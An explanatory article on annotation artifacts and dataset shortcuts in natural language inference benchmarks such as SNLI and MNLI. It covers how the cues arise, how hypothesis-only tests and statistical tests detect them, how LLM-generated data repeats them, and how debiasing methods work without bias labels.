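# Dataset shortcuts in language models and debiasing without bias labels

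## Benchmarks, shortcuts and what it means to have no bias labels

A dataset shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns from an accidental pattern in its training data. The rule works only while the pattern holds. Debiasing is training that tries to keep a model from relying on such a rule. "Bias" here means the statistical pattern, not social prejudice. Much of the work on language models concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral").

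*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives an example of a shortcut. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock," and the hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The label is contradiction, because someone who sells sticks takes money for them. But negation words in this dataset appear mostly in contradictions, so a model can make a good guess from the word "not" alone, without the premise. The same premise comes with two other hypotheses, one about there being at least three people on the dock (entailment) and one about the woman providing for her family (neutral). Neither contains "not", so the rule "not means contradiction" picks the right sentence out of the three without using any information about selling or money.

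### The two datasets

The example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how it was built. About 2,500 paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk saw photo captions without the photos. For each caption, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise, the new ones became the hypotheses, and the three instructions became the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. The corpus contains 570,152 pairs, split almost equally among the three labels.

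The labels are good. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label without seeing the first one, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of those cases. Gururangan and colleagues likewise say that the pairs with telltale words are not individually wrong. The problem is that some kinds of contradiction are far too common in the dataset and others too rare.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure on more varied text. Their Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI or MNLI) has about 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres that include government reports, fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. A worker again read each premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label.

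Both datasets are benchmarks, meaning they are split the same way for everyone and scored by an agreed measure. Developers fit a model on the training set (550,152 pairs in SNLI, 392,702 in MNLI), choose its settings on a smaller development (or validation) set, and report accuracy on a test set not used in either step.

### From scores to a loss

Two models, BERT and RoBERTa, recur in this literature. BERT, introduced at Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), is a neural network that learned general patterns of English mainly by filling in masked words in books and Wikipedia. RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) has the same design but was trained for longer on about ten times as much text.

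A developer turns BERT into an NLI classifier by fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train all of its pre-trained parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) on labelled premise–hypothesis pairs. The only new part is an output layer. BERT's base version condenses each pair into 768 numbers, so an output layer for three labels adds 2,304 weights to a network of 110 million.

The output layer gives each label a score, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into class probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small. A model that has learned only the rule about "not" might give the following logits to every hypothesis containing the word.

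| Label | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability | Loss if this label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Neutral | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| Entailment | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

The loss on the bamboo sticks pair is 0.41. The rule gives the wrong answer on other MNLI pairs. In one, the premise mentions 8 million in relief for emergency housing, and the hypothesis adds that the money "was still not enough to solve the problem". The premise doesn't settle whether that is true, so the label is neutral and the loss is 1.41. A pair like this, where the cue is present but points to the wrong label, is a counterexample. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that nine in ten hypotheses with "not" are contradictions and the tenth is neutral. The rule's average loss is then 0.51, against 1.10 for a model that gives each label a probability of one third.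 The rule lowers the loss without using the premise, and the formula has no term that penalizes this.

### Testing on data that share the cue

Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they do not. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) write the first case as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y) and the second as P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y), where X is the input and Y the label. They report that BERT-base's accuracy drops by more than 20% from in-distribution to out-of-distribution test data.

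The definition is loose, because distributions can differ in ways unrelated to shortcuts. MNLI's training set, for example, covers only five of its ten genres. Its "matched" test set comes from those five and its "mismatched" test set from the other five. BERT-base scores 84.6% on the matched set and 83.4% on the mismatched one, but this small drop doesn't show that the model is robust to shortcuts. Workers wrote the hypotheses in both sets to the same three instructions, so the same telltale words appear in both. Gururangan and colleagues found that a classifier that sees only hypotheses does nearly as well on the mismatched set as on the matched one. Debiasing research therefore uses "out-of-distribution" in a narrower sense, to mean test data in which the cues behave differently. The clearest example is a challenge set, which researchers build so that a particular shortcut gives wrong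 answers.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, define the narrower sense precisely. They split an input *x* into *b(x)*, the features that happen to predict the label in the training data, and *g(x)*, the features that bear on the task, here the meaning of the two sentences. They assume that the two are independent given the label, which is a strong assumption for language. If *b(x)* is the presence of "not", the probability of each label given that word, *p(y | b(x))*, changes between training and test, even though the word may remain equally frequent. A model that relies on the training probability will judge that "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love cats". Deleting negation words from the data would not fix this, because "not" also carries meaning that the task needs.

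### A cue, a shortcut and a failure are three different things

A cue is a surface feature of a dataset, such as a word or a sentence length, that predicts the label but isn't what the task is meant to test. A cue introduced by the way annotators wrote or labelled the examples is called an annotation artifact. A shortcut is a model's decision rule that relies on a cue. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between data and model in their survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, and add that a model trained on data with spurious correlations could in theory use only the relevant features. A failure is a wrong answer on new data. People easily infer a shortcut from a cue, or a failure from a shortcut, but neither inference is safe.

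A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can label many SNLI examples correctly. This proves that the dataset contains cues, but it is weak evidence that a model given both sentences relies on them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took examples that a hypothesis-only model labels correctly and edited the premise so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis as it was. A model that relied on the cues in the hypothesis would keep its old answer. Their RoBERTa-base models, trained on both sentences, used the new premise and often overrode a strong signal from the hypothesis. That study tested one architecture on two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets, and included models that get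 their examples in the prompt instead of through training. In those experiments, some models given the full input did rely on only part of it, depending on the task and the data. The presence of a cue is therefore only a reason to check whether a model uses it as a shortcut.

A shortcut doesn't always cause failures. It mostly gives right answers on in-distribution data, which is why training doesn't remove it. It can also shift the probabilities too little to change the answer, for example when "not" adds one point to the contradiction logit while comparing the two sentences adds five to the correct label's logit.

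A lower score on another dataset also doesn't prove that a model learned a shortcut. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, a strong model from before BERT, on MNLI. It scored 72.3% on the matched test set and 60.7% on SNLI. The model may have learned cues that are weaker in SNLI, or it may have scored lower because SNLI uses photo captions, which were not in its training data. Distinguishing these explanations requires a test that changes the cue and as little else as possible.

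### How much a method may know about the cue

Debiasing methods differ in what someone has to supply before training starts, and comparing their scores without regard to this is misleading.

A known-bias method needs a description of the cue. The description can be as precise as a list of negation words or as vague as "something in the hypothesis gives the label away". He and colleagues tried both kinds, training one classifier on hypotheses alone and another on hand-made features such as word overlap, length difference and the presence of "not" or "n't".

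Another option, which takes more work, is to label every training example with its cue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sorted MNLI into six groups, one for each combination of the three labels with "negation" or "no negation". Their training set had 206,175 examples, and the smallest group, entailments with a negation word, had 1,521. Ordinary fine-tuned BERT scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the group it handled worst. When training stopped after a few passes through the data, minimising the worst group's loss instead of the average loss raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points.

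Even labels this thorough depend on how someone defines the cue. Sagawa and colleagues counted *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* as negation words but left out *not*, so the sentence about the bamboo sticks would have gone into the "no negation" group.

Many methods that train without cue labels still use them on the validation set. Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or when to stop training, and these methods choose them by worst-group accuracy, which requires cue labels. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared 20 algorithms under three conditions, with cue labels available for both training and validation, for validation only, and for neither. On six of the datasets, choosing settings by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15 points on average, compared with choosing them with the groups known. Choosing by accuracy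 on the worst *class*, which needs only the ordinary task labels, lowered it by 1.8 points.

That is good news for model selection, but it does not mean that the methods work without labels. On MNLI, with no cue labels at any stage, ordinary training reached 66.4% on the worst group and none of the alternatives exceeded 66.8%. Yang and colleagues classify this version of MNLI more as a case of rare negation groups than of tight correlation between negation and label, and they saw little improvement from any current algorithm when groups were rare. Still, comparing these results with the 77.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with full labels gives an idea of how much the labels help.

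In the strictest setting, a method gets neither a description of the bias nor any cue labels, and is called bias-agnostic. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, count a bias as unknown when the available information is too imprecise for existing methods to identify the examples that contain it. They had to simulate this condition because the cues in their datasets were already well known, so they used the challenge sets only for the final evaluation.

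According to He and colleagues, good performance on the shifted data is impossible without additional information. If they are right, a bias-agnostic method must get that information from somewhere, and in practice it comes from an assumption about learning. The most common assumption is that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task itself, so any example that a small or barely trained model gets right is suspect. This can flag the wrong examples, because some are easy without containing a shortcut, and a model restricted to crude features can still be right for valid reasons.

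### Known-bias methods that became bias-agnostic

Much of the later work builds on two training schemes, product of experts and learned-mixin, which began as known-bias methods. Both pair the main model with a bias model that is meant to capture only the shortcut cues. The two models' predictions are combined during training, so the main model gains little from learning what the bias model already captures. In learned-mixin, the main model also learns how much weight to give the bias model's prediction on each example. Only the main model is used at test time.

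Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) proposed both schemes in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He and colleagues arrived at product of experts at the same time. Both groups built their bias models from prior knowledge of the cue, and the subtitle of the Clark paper includes the phrase "Known Dataset Biases". Clark and colleagues also chose a setting for one variant of learned-mixin on the test set, because they had no suitable validation set. They flag this as an important caveat, and it gave the method another source of knowledge about the cue.

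Neither scheme's loss contains a term for negation or word overlap, however. Any knowledge of the cue enters through the bias model, so the schemes are bias-agnostic only when the bias model is built without a description of the cue. Utama and colleagues trained a copy of the main model on a small random sample of the data. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used all the data but a network of only 4 million parameters. Bias models like these, kept crude by a limit on size, data or training time, are weak learners. Other designs soon followed. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) combines models of different capacity, and Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, derived the bias model from the shallow layers of the main model. The term "product of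 experts" therefore refers to a way of combining two models, regardless of how much was known about the cue.

Most of these methods date from 2019 to 2023, and their developers worked on models of about 100 million parameters, typically BERT-base. The reported gains over BERT-base are therefore gains over a model that had a lot of room for improvement even without debiasing. In the studies that Du and colleagues review, larger versions of the same model lose less accuracy out-of-distribution than smaller ones. Pre-training also matters in these studies, where RoBERTa-base beats BERT-base by around 20% on a challenge set aimed at word overlap, without any debiasing.

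## How the making of a dataset leaves cues to the label

The cues in SNLI and MNLI come from how workers wrote the three hypotheses for each premise. In the SNLI instructions, Bowman and colleagues gave example hypotheses for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field": "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). Workers were free to write something quite different, but they kept their sentences short, typically around seven words. A few reused one sentence for many captions, and the FAQ page later warned against this.

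Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers fell into habits that let them write quickly, and the example in the instructions shows one habit for each label. A worker can write an entailed sentence by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors", or by deleting words. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A worker can write a neutral sentence by adding something the caption leaves open, such as a purpose ("to catch a stick"), an adjective like "sad" or a superlative like "favorite".

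A worker can easily write a contradiction by negating the caption. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, a 2025 re-analysis of these artifacts, gives the example of a caption about a boy in a large pool, which becomes "Nobody is in a pool". The other easy option is to name something incompatible with the caption. Most photo captions describe an activity that a sleeping person can't be doing, so "sleeping" became a sign of contradiction. So did "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

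In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) counted how often words in the hypothesis occur with each label. The percentages below show how many of the training hypotheses containing a word have the label in that row. A word unrelated to the label would be near 33%. Capitalized words begin the sentence.

| Label | Quick way to write it | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Generalize, or delete words | outdoors 78.8%, instrument 74.4%, animal 68.5% | Several 54.7%, Yes 54.4%, various 53.7% |
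| Neutral | Add a detail or a purpose | vacation 91.0%, winning 89.9%, favorite 88.7% | addition 69.6%, also 68.6%, locals 65.7% |
| Contradiction | Negate, or name something incompatible | Nobody 99.7%, No 95.8%, cats 93.4% | None 85.4%, refused 80.5%, never 79.0% |

Phrases can be stronger cues than single words. Sentences containing "outdoors" are labelled entailment 78.8% of the time, but those that consist of "A", two more words and then "outdoors" are labelled entailment 95.9% of the time. Some cues would be hard to guess in advance, and a list of negation words would miss them. In SNLI, for example, 85.2% of the hypotheses that mention "video games" are contradictions.

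Length is also a cue. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be longer than entailed ones because they contain added details. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral.

### A classifier that never sees the premise

Even the words most strongly associated with a label are fairly rare, so any single word helps predict the label for only a small part of the dataset. To measure how well all the cues together predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. They used fastText, a simple off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. If the hypotheses contained no cues to the label, the classifier should do no better than always choosing the most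 common label.

| Test set | Most common label | fastText, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

These accuracies include examples labeled correctly by chance. If the classifier could identify the correct label for some share of the examples and chose the most common label for the rest, that share would be about 50% in SNLI and 29% in MNLI's matched set. The cues are weaker in MNLI, possibly because its premises come from more varied genres.

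Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into "easy" examples, which fastText got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They tested three strong models of the time that read both sentences. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. Such reliance would produce this gap, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. For example, a sentence that replaces "dog" with "animal" contains a cue, but it is also easy to infer from the original.

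The hypothesis-only test is now a routine check on new datasets, but a low score doesn't always mean that the hypotheses contain no cues. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two versions of Google's Gemma model scored between 21% and 29% without the premise. It takes these scores, which are below the 33.3% expected from guessing, as evidence that the dataset is robust to simple artifacts. But the scores are F1, which combines precision and recall. With three equally common labels, a model that gave every hypothesis the same label would have an average F1 of about 17%. A model that mostly gives one answer can therefore get a low F1 even if the hypotheses contain cues. Training a classifier on the hypotheses, as Gururangan and colleagues did, is a stricter test because the classifier can learn the cues.

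### Datasets that nobody wrote to a label

If the habits of workers are the cause, datasets made in other ways should have fewer cues. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. People wrote hypotheses on request only for SNLI and MNLI. In five others, people judged existing sentence pairs. The remaining three were converted from datasets for other language tasks. The results below are development-set accuracies, with the largest dataset first.

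| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Examples | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to a label | 550,000 | 69.2% | 33.8% |
| MNLI (matched) | Workers wrote them to a label | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates, converted from another task | 150,000 | 86.2% | 65.3% |
| FN+ | One word replaced, converted from another task | 150,000 | 62.4% | 56.8% |
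| JOCI | Generated by software, then judged | 30,000 | 61.6% | 57.7% |
| SciTail | Science exam answers, then judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 50.4% |
| SICK | Sentences edited by rule, then judged | 10,000 | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions, then judged | 10,000 | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| ADD-1 | One adjective added or removed, then judged | 5,000 | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| DPR | Pronoun replaced, converted from another task | 3,400 | 50.2% | 50.2% |

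On six datasets, the network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Its relative gain over that baseline was largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose sentences workers wrote to fit a given label. Its accuracy was about double the baseline on SNLI, more than 50% above it on MNLI, and at most about a third above it on the others. This fits the explanation, because an author can't shape a sentence to suit a label that is decided only after the sentence is written.

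Automatic paraphrasing can also leave cues to the label. In FN+, software replaced a word with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 hypotheses by hand. Of those the network correctly labeled entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those it correctly labeled not entailed. The network could apparently get answers right by detecting bad grammar.

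Each hypothesis in SPR states that someone or something in the premise had a certain property, such as being sentient. A model can guess the label without the premise if it knows, for example, that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a separate category of bias, because using world knowledge is not strictly wrong. A high hypothesis-only score can therefore come from world knowledge rather than an artifact.

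They saw no general trend by method of construction among the datasets where workers did not write examples to fit a given label. However, the four datasets where the network gained nothing are the four smallest, with 10,000 examples or fewer. The network may have had too little data there to learn the cues.

There is some evidence that SICK's hypotheses contain cues to the label, and that some of these cues are shared with SNLI and MNLI. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained hypothesis-only models on SNLI and on MNLI and tested them on SICK. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random example with a given label above a random example without it, where 0.5 is chance. The SNLI model reached 0.625 and the MNLI model 0.608. On JOCI, the SNLI model was at chance (0.508) and the MNLI model fell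 below it (0.459), so the cues learned from MNLI tended to favor the wrong label there.

### Testing every word

Early studies chose the cutoff for their lists of telltale words by judgment. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced this with a statistical test based on a strict assumption. They argue that no single word in a language understanding task should carry information about the label, because meaning comes from how words combine. Each label should therefore be equally likely for every word. They call a task that satisfies this a competency problem.

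Gardner and colleagues model the bias that annotators introduce as the rejection of some examples. In a task with two labels, for example, 100 candidate examples might contain the word "amazing", 50 of them positive and 50 negative. An annotator keeps all the positive ones but rejects each negative one with probability *r*. If *r* is 0.5, about 25 negative examples remain, and the share of positive ones rises from 50% to 67%. In general the share is 1/(2 − *r*). Gardner and colleagues do not claim that annotators think this way, only that the result looks similar. The share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the bias.

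The test asks whether a word's share of one label is too high to be chance. If the word occurs *n* times, a fraction *p̂* of them with the label, and *p*₀ is the fraction expected without bias, then

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

SNLI has three labels, so *p*₀ is 1/3. For a word that occurs in 1,000 examples, half of them with one label, the numerator of *z* is 0.5 − 0.333 = 0.167. The denominator is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 1,000), or about 0.0149. So *z* is about 11, meaning the label's share is about 11 standard errors above chance.

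SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and some would seem correlated with a label just by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000 (a Bonferroni correction), which puts the threshold at a *z* of about 5. The more often a word occurs, the less uneven its distribution across labels has to be to cross that threshold.

| Occurrences of the word | Share of one label needed to count as an artifact |
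|---|---|
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 35.7% |
| 100,000 | 34.1% |

Larger datasets show more artifacts because the test can detect a weaker bias when a word occurs more often. If a word appears with one label 37% of the time, the test misses it at 1,000 occurrences and flags it at 10,000, although the annotators' bias is the same. When Gardner and colleagues ran the test on a random 24% of SNLI, they found many fewer artifacts than in the full dataset.

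An analysis of the full data found far more cues to the label than earlier studies had. The words with the highest *z* for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which people use to write purpose clauses. Ranking words by share alone would put both far below "Nobody".

A word's association with a label can be statistically significant but too weak to help much in guessing the label, as with a share of 34.1%. To see whether models pick up such associations, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a small language model trained on SNLI. The model's probability for a label was higher for the 50 words with the highest *z* for that label than for the 50 with the lowest, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth of the size, a similar experiment with another model found a difference of only 2.2 points. Gardner and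 colleagues note that a one-word input is unnatural and that a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

Under the rejection model, using more annotators should also help if their habits differ, because the differences will partly cancel out. Shared habits will remain, and SNLI's 2,500 workers may have had some because they had all read the same example about the dogs.

### Some words are evidence

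A word that correlates with a label can be real evidence for it, which makes it hard to treat every correlation as an artifact. A film review that contains "amazing", for example, is probably positive. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful for sorting reviews. They object to the correlation in a test of understanding, because "amazing" can also occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader would notice the negation or sarcasm.

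Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, thinks this fails to distinguish two kinds of correlation. Suppose reviewers who like pizza write "the pizza was amazing", so that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Other reviewers may well dislike pizza, but few people use "amazing" for something bad. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentence positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Eisenstein calls the label counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature never changes the label. The correlations worth removing are those where a word predicts the label even though the label is invariant to it, as with "pizza".

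He also shows that the stricter standard is unrealistic. Suppose reviews take the form "the pizza was great" or "the pizza wasn't great", half of them are positive, and one in ten uses a negation, whatever its verdict. Then 90% of the reviews containing a positive adjective are positive. To lower that share to 50%, half of the favorable reviews would have to say something like "the pizza wasn't disappointing". People don't ordinarily write that way, so the imbalance arises without any annotator bias.

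Eisenstein's criterion works well for "pizza" but doesn't settle the case of negation, which started this research. Adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes the correct label, so the label isn't invariant to it. He acknowledges that neither his view nor Gardner's gives a reason to single out negation. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like negation, which matter to the label without fully determining it, are more common in language tasks than irrelevant ones like "pizza".

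In SNLI, "not" appears too often with contradictions. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation goes with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. The *z*-test can't reveal this because it uses only one dataset. It flags both "amazing" and "not", and telling which correlation will hold elsewhere requires some knowledge of the task. Eisenstein's central claim is that spurious correlations can't be meaningfully defined without such knowledge, which fits the view of He and colleagues that a model can't do well on shifted data without additional information.

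### When language models write the data

Developers now often have language models write training and test data, which is cheaper than paying workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers received, including the example about the dogs. Each model wrote hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training captions. The researchers hand-checked the labels of 300 pairs from each source and then trained hypothesis-only classifiers, including one based on BERT.

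| Author of the hypotheses | Labels the researchers agreed with | Hypothesis-only BERT | Same, but trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 92.7% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7% | 91% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 86% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 96% | 88% |

GPT-4 produced the most accurate labels but also the strongest cues, so checking the labels for accuracy does not reveal the cues. Its contradictions were very repetitive. For a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, an SNLI worker put them in the living room, and GPT-4 had them "swimming in a pool". That phrase appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, which is over a fifth of them if the labels are evenly split. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, reports that ten well-chosen words are enough to classify more than 60% of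 the hypotheses from any of the three models correctly. On SNLI, a classifier using ten words barely does better than always guessing the most common label.

The models write hypotheses in ways that resemble the workers'. They use more general terms for entailment ("person", "outdoors"), add intentions for neutral ("trying", "enjoying") and negate or change the activity for contradiction. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses does better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's own. Copying from SNLI is an unlikely explanation, since the models' hypotheses share few words with SNLI's for the same caption and label. The prompt seems to matter, as it did for the workers. "There", "catch" and "couch" all appear in the prompt's example, and each is a cue to the label in at least one model's hypotheses.

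The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage. SNLI had 2,500 writers, while a single model generated each new dataset. The model answered each request separately, without access to its earlier answers, even after it had used the swimming pool thousands of times. The researchers also tried only one prompt, and a different one might have produced more variety. They recommend filtering the output before use.

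Recent datasets still contain cues to the label. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, classified texts from 14 benchmarks using only six surface features, including length, the number of negation words and the amount of hedging. The AUC was 0.591 on SNLI and 0.641 on MNLI. It reached 0.821 on MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical papers with false answers written by a model. On HaluEval QA, which also contains accurate and hallucinated answers, it reached 0.973, largely because the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Such cues spread when people reuse data. HaluBench, a later benchmark, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, along with their labels.

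In MedHallu, each label has its own author, so any difference in style between the two authors predicts the label. The same can happen in the data used to train chatbots. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". A cheap way to make such pairs is to take every chosen answer from a large model and every rejected one from a smaller model.

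Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out what this does to a feature that shouldn't matter, such as bullet points. Suppose the large model uses them in 70% of its answers and the small one in 30%. In 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7), only the chosen answer has them, and someone who always picks the answer with bullet points is right. In 42% of pairs both answers have them or neither does, and a coin toss is right half the time. The total is 49% + 21% = 70%, without any attention to quality. The general formula is

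accuracy = ½ + ½ |*p*_c − *p*_r|

where *p*_c and *p*_r are the rates at which the two models use the feature. As in the rejection model, the number of examples plays no part, so more data from the same two models doesn't dilute the cue. An overall rate can also hide a cue. If the large model uses more bullet points for mathematics and fewer for other prompts, the two gaps may cancel on average, but a model that recognizes the topic can still exploit both.

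Curci and colleagues tested the effect on training with a preference dataset in which many models had written the answers and another model had judged them. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from a pair of models, one large and one small. Training on the original data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, by 4.8 points across four benchmarks. Training on the replacements lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over several such pairs.

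That comparison changes two things, because the original data had both more authors and a judge. But adding authors without a judge also recovered part of the loss for most of the models trained, which supports the idea that the narrow range of authors caused the loss. More authors help because the model that tends to use bullet points no longer always wrote the chosen answer. Adding authors can't remove a cue that the better models share, though. If stronger models generally write longer answers, length will predict the label no matter how many of them contribute.

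## Why training learns the cue, and how test sets reveal it

Cross-entropy training encourages a model to rely on a cue as a shortcut, because examples the model already gets right with confidence have little further influence on it.

Each training step changes the parameters in proportion to the gradient, the slope of the loss. For cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the correct label's logit is *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability the model gives to that label. An example therefore pushes its correct logit up with a strength of 0.5 when *p* is 0.5, but only 0.1 when *p* is 0.9.

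Suppose a cue points to the right label in 90 of 100 examples and the wrong one in 10, with two possible labels. The feature the task is about, such as whether two sentences conflict, gives the right label in all 100. A model that has learned only the cue does best by assigning a probability of 0.9 to the label the cue points to.

| | Before training | After learning the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Push from each of the 90 examples that agree with the cue | 0.5 | 0.1 |
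| Push from each of the 10 counterexamples | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total push towards using the cue | 45 − 5 = 40 | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Total push towards using the task feature | 45 + 5 = 50 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

The 90 agreeing examples still push a little towards the task feature, and just as much towards the cue. Only the 10 counterexamples push more towards the task feature than towards the cue. The total push towards the task feature has fallen to 36% of what it was, and it falls further for more reliable cues, to 4% if the cue is right 99% of the time and 0.4% if it is right 99.9% of the time.

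For the model to learn the cue first, the cue must also be easier to learn, because in this arithmetic the task feature gets the stronger push before training, 50 against 40. The counterexamples keep pushing the model away from the cue for as long as it gets them wrong. The shortcut therefore lasts only if training stops early or the model gets the counterexamples right in some other way, for example by memorizing them.

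### A planted cue

It is hard to measure how fast a model learns a natural cue, because sentences with "not" differ from other sentences in many ways. Utama and colleagues therefore planted an artificial cue. In 30% of MNLI's training examples, they put a number code for a label before the hypothesis (0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment, 2 for neutral). For the contradiction "Jobs never held onto an idea for long", the right code was 0, and a wrong code was a number such as 1. They made four versions of the data, in which the code was right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In the 90% version, 27% of all training examples had a right code, 3% had a wrong one and 70% had none.

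They fine-tuned BERT-base on each version and tested it repeatedly during training. One test set had the right code on every example, and another had the same sentences with a wrong code on every example, so only the code could cause a difference in accuracy. Early in training, accuracy reached 100% with the right codes and dropped to almost 0% with the wrong ones, so BERT was following the code regardless of the rest of the sentence. This pattern appeared in all four versions and was clearest when the code was right 90% of the time.

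A single digit is probably easier to learn than most natural cues, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly BERT learns about "not". The evidence from ordinary MNLI is weaker. Utama and colleagues tracked the losses within each batch and found that, early in training, a quarter of them were already below 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9 for the correct label, while most were still high. The low losses could come from cues or from examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. Their debiasing method relies on this early stage to find the examples that contain a cue.

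### Simplicity bias

The tendency of training to find simple rules is known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines simplicity for artificial data by counting the cuts needed to separate positive from negative examples along a feature, with fewer cuts meaning a simpler feature. If the feature is a single number, and all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, one cut separates them. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, it takes four cuts.

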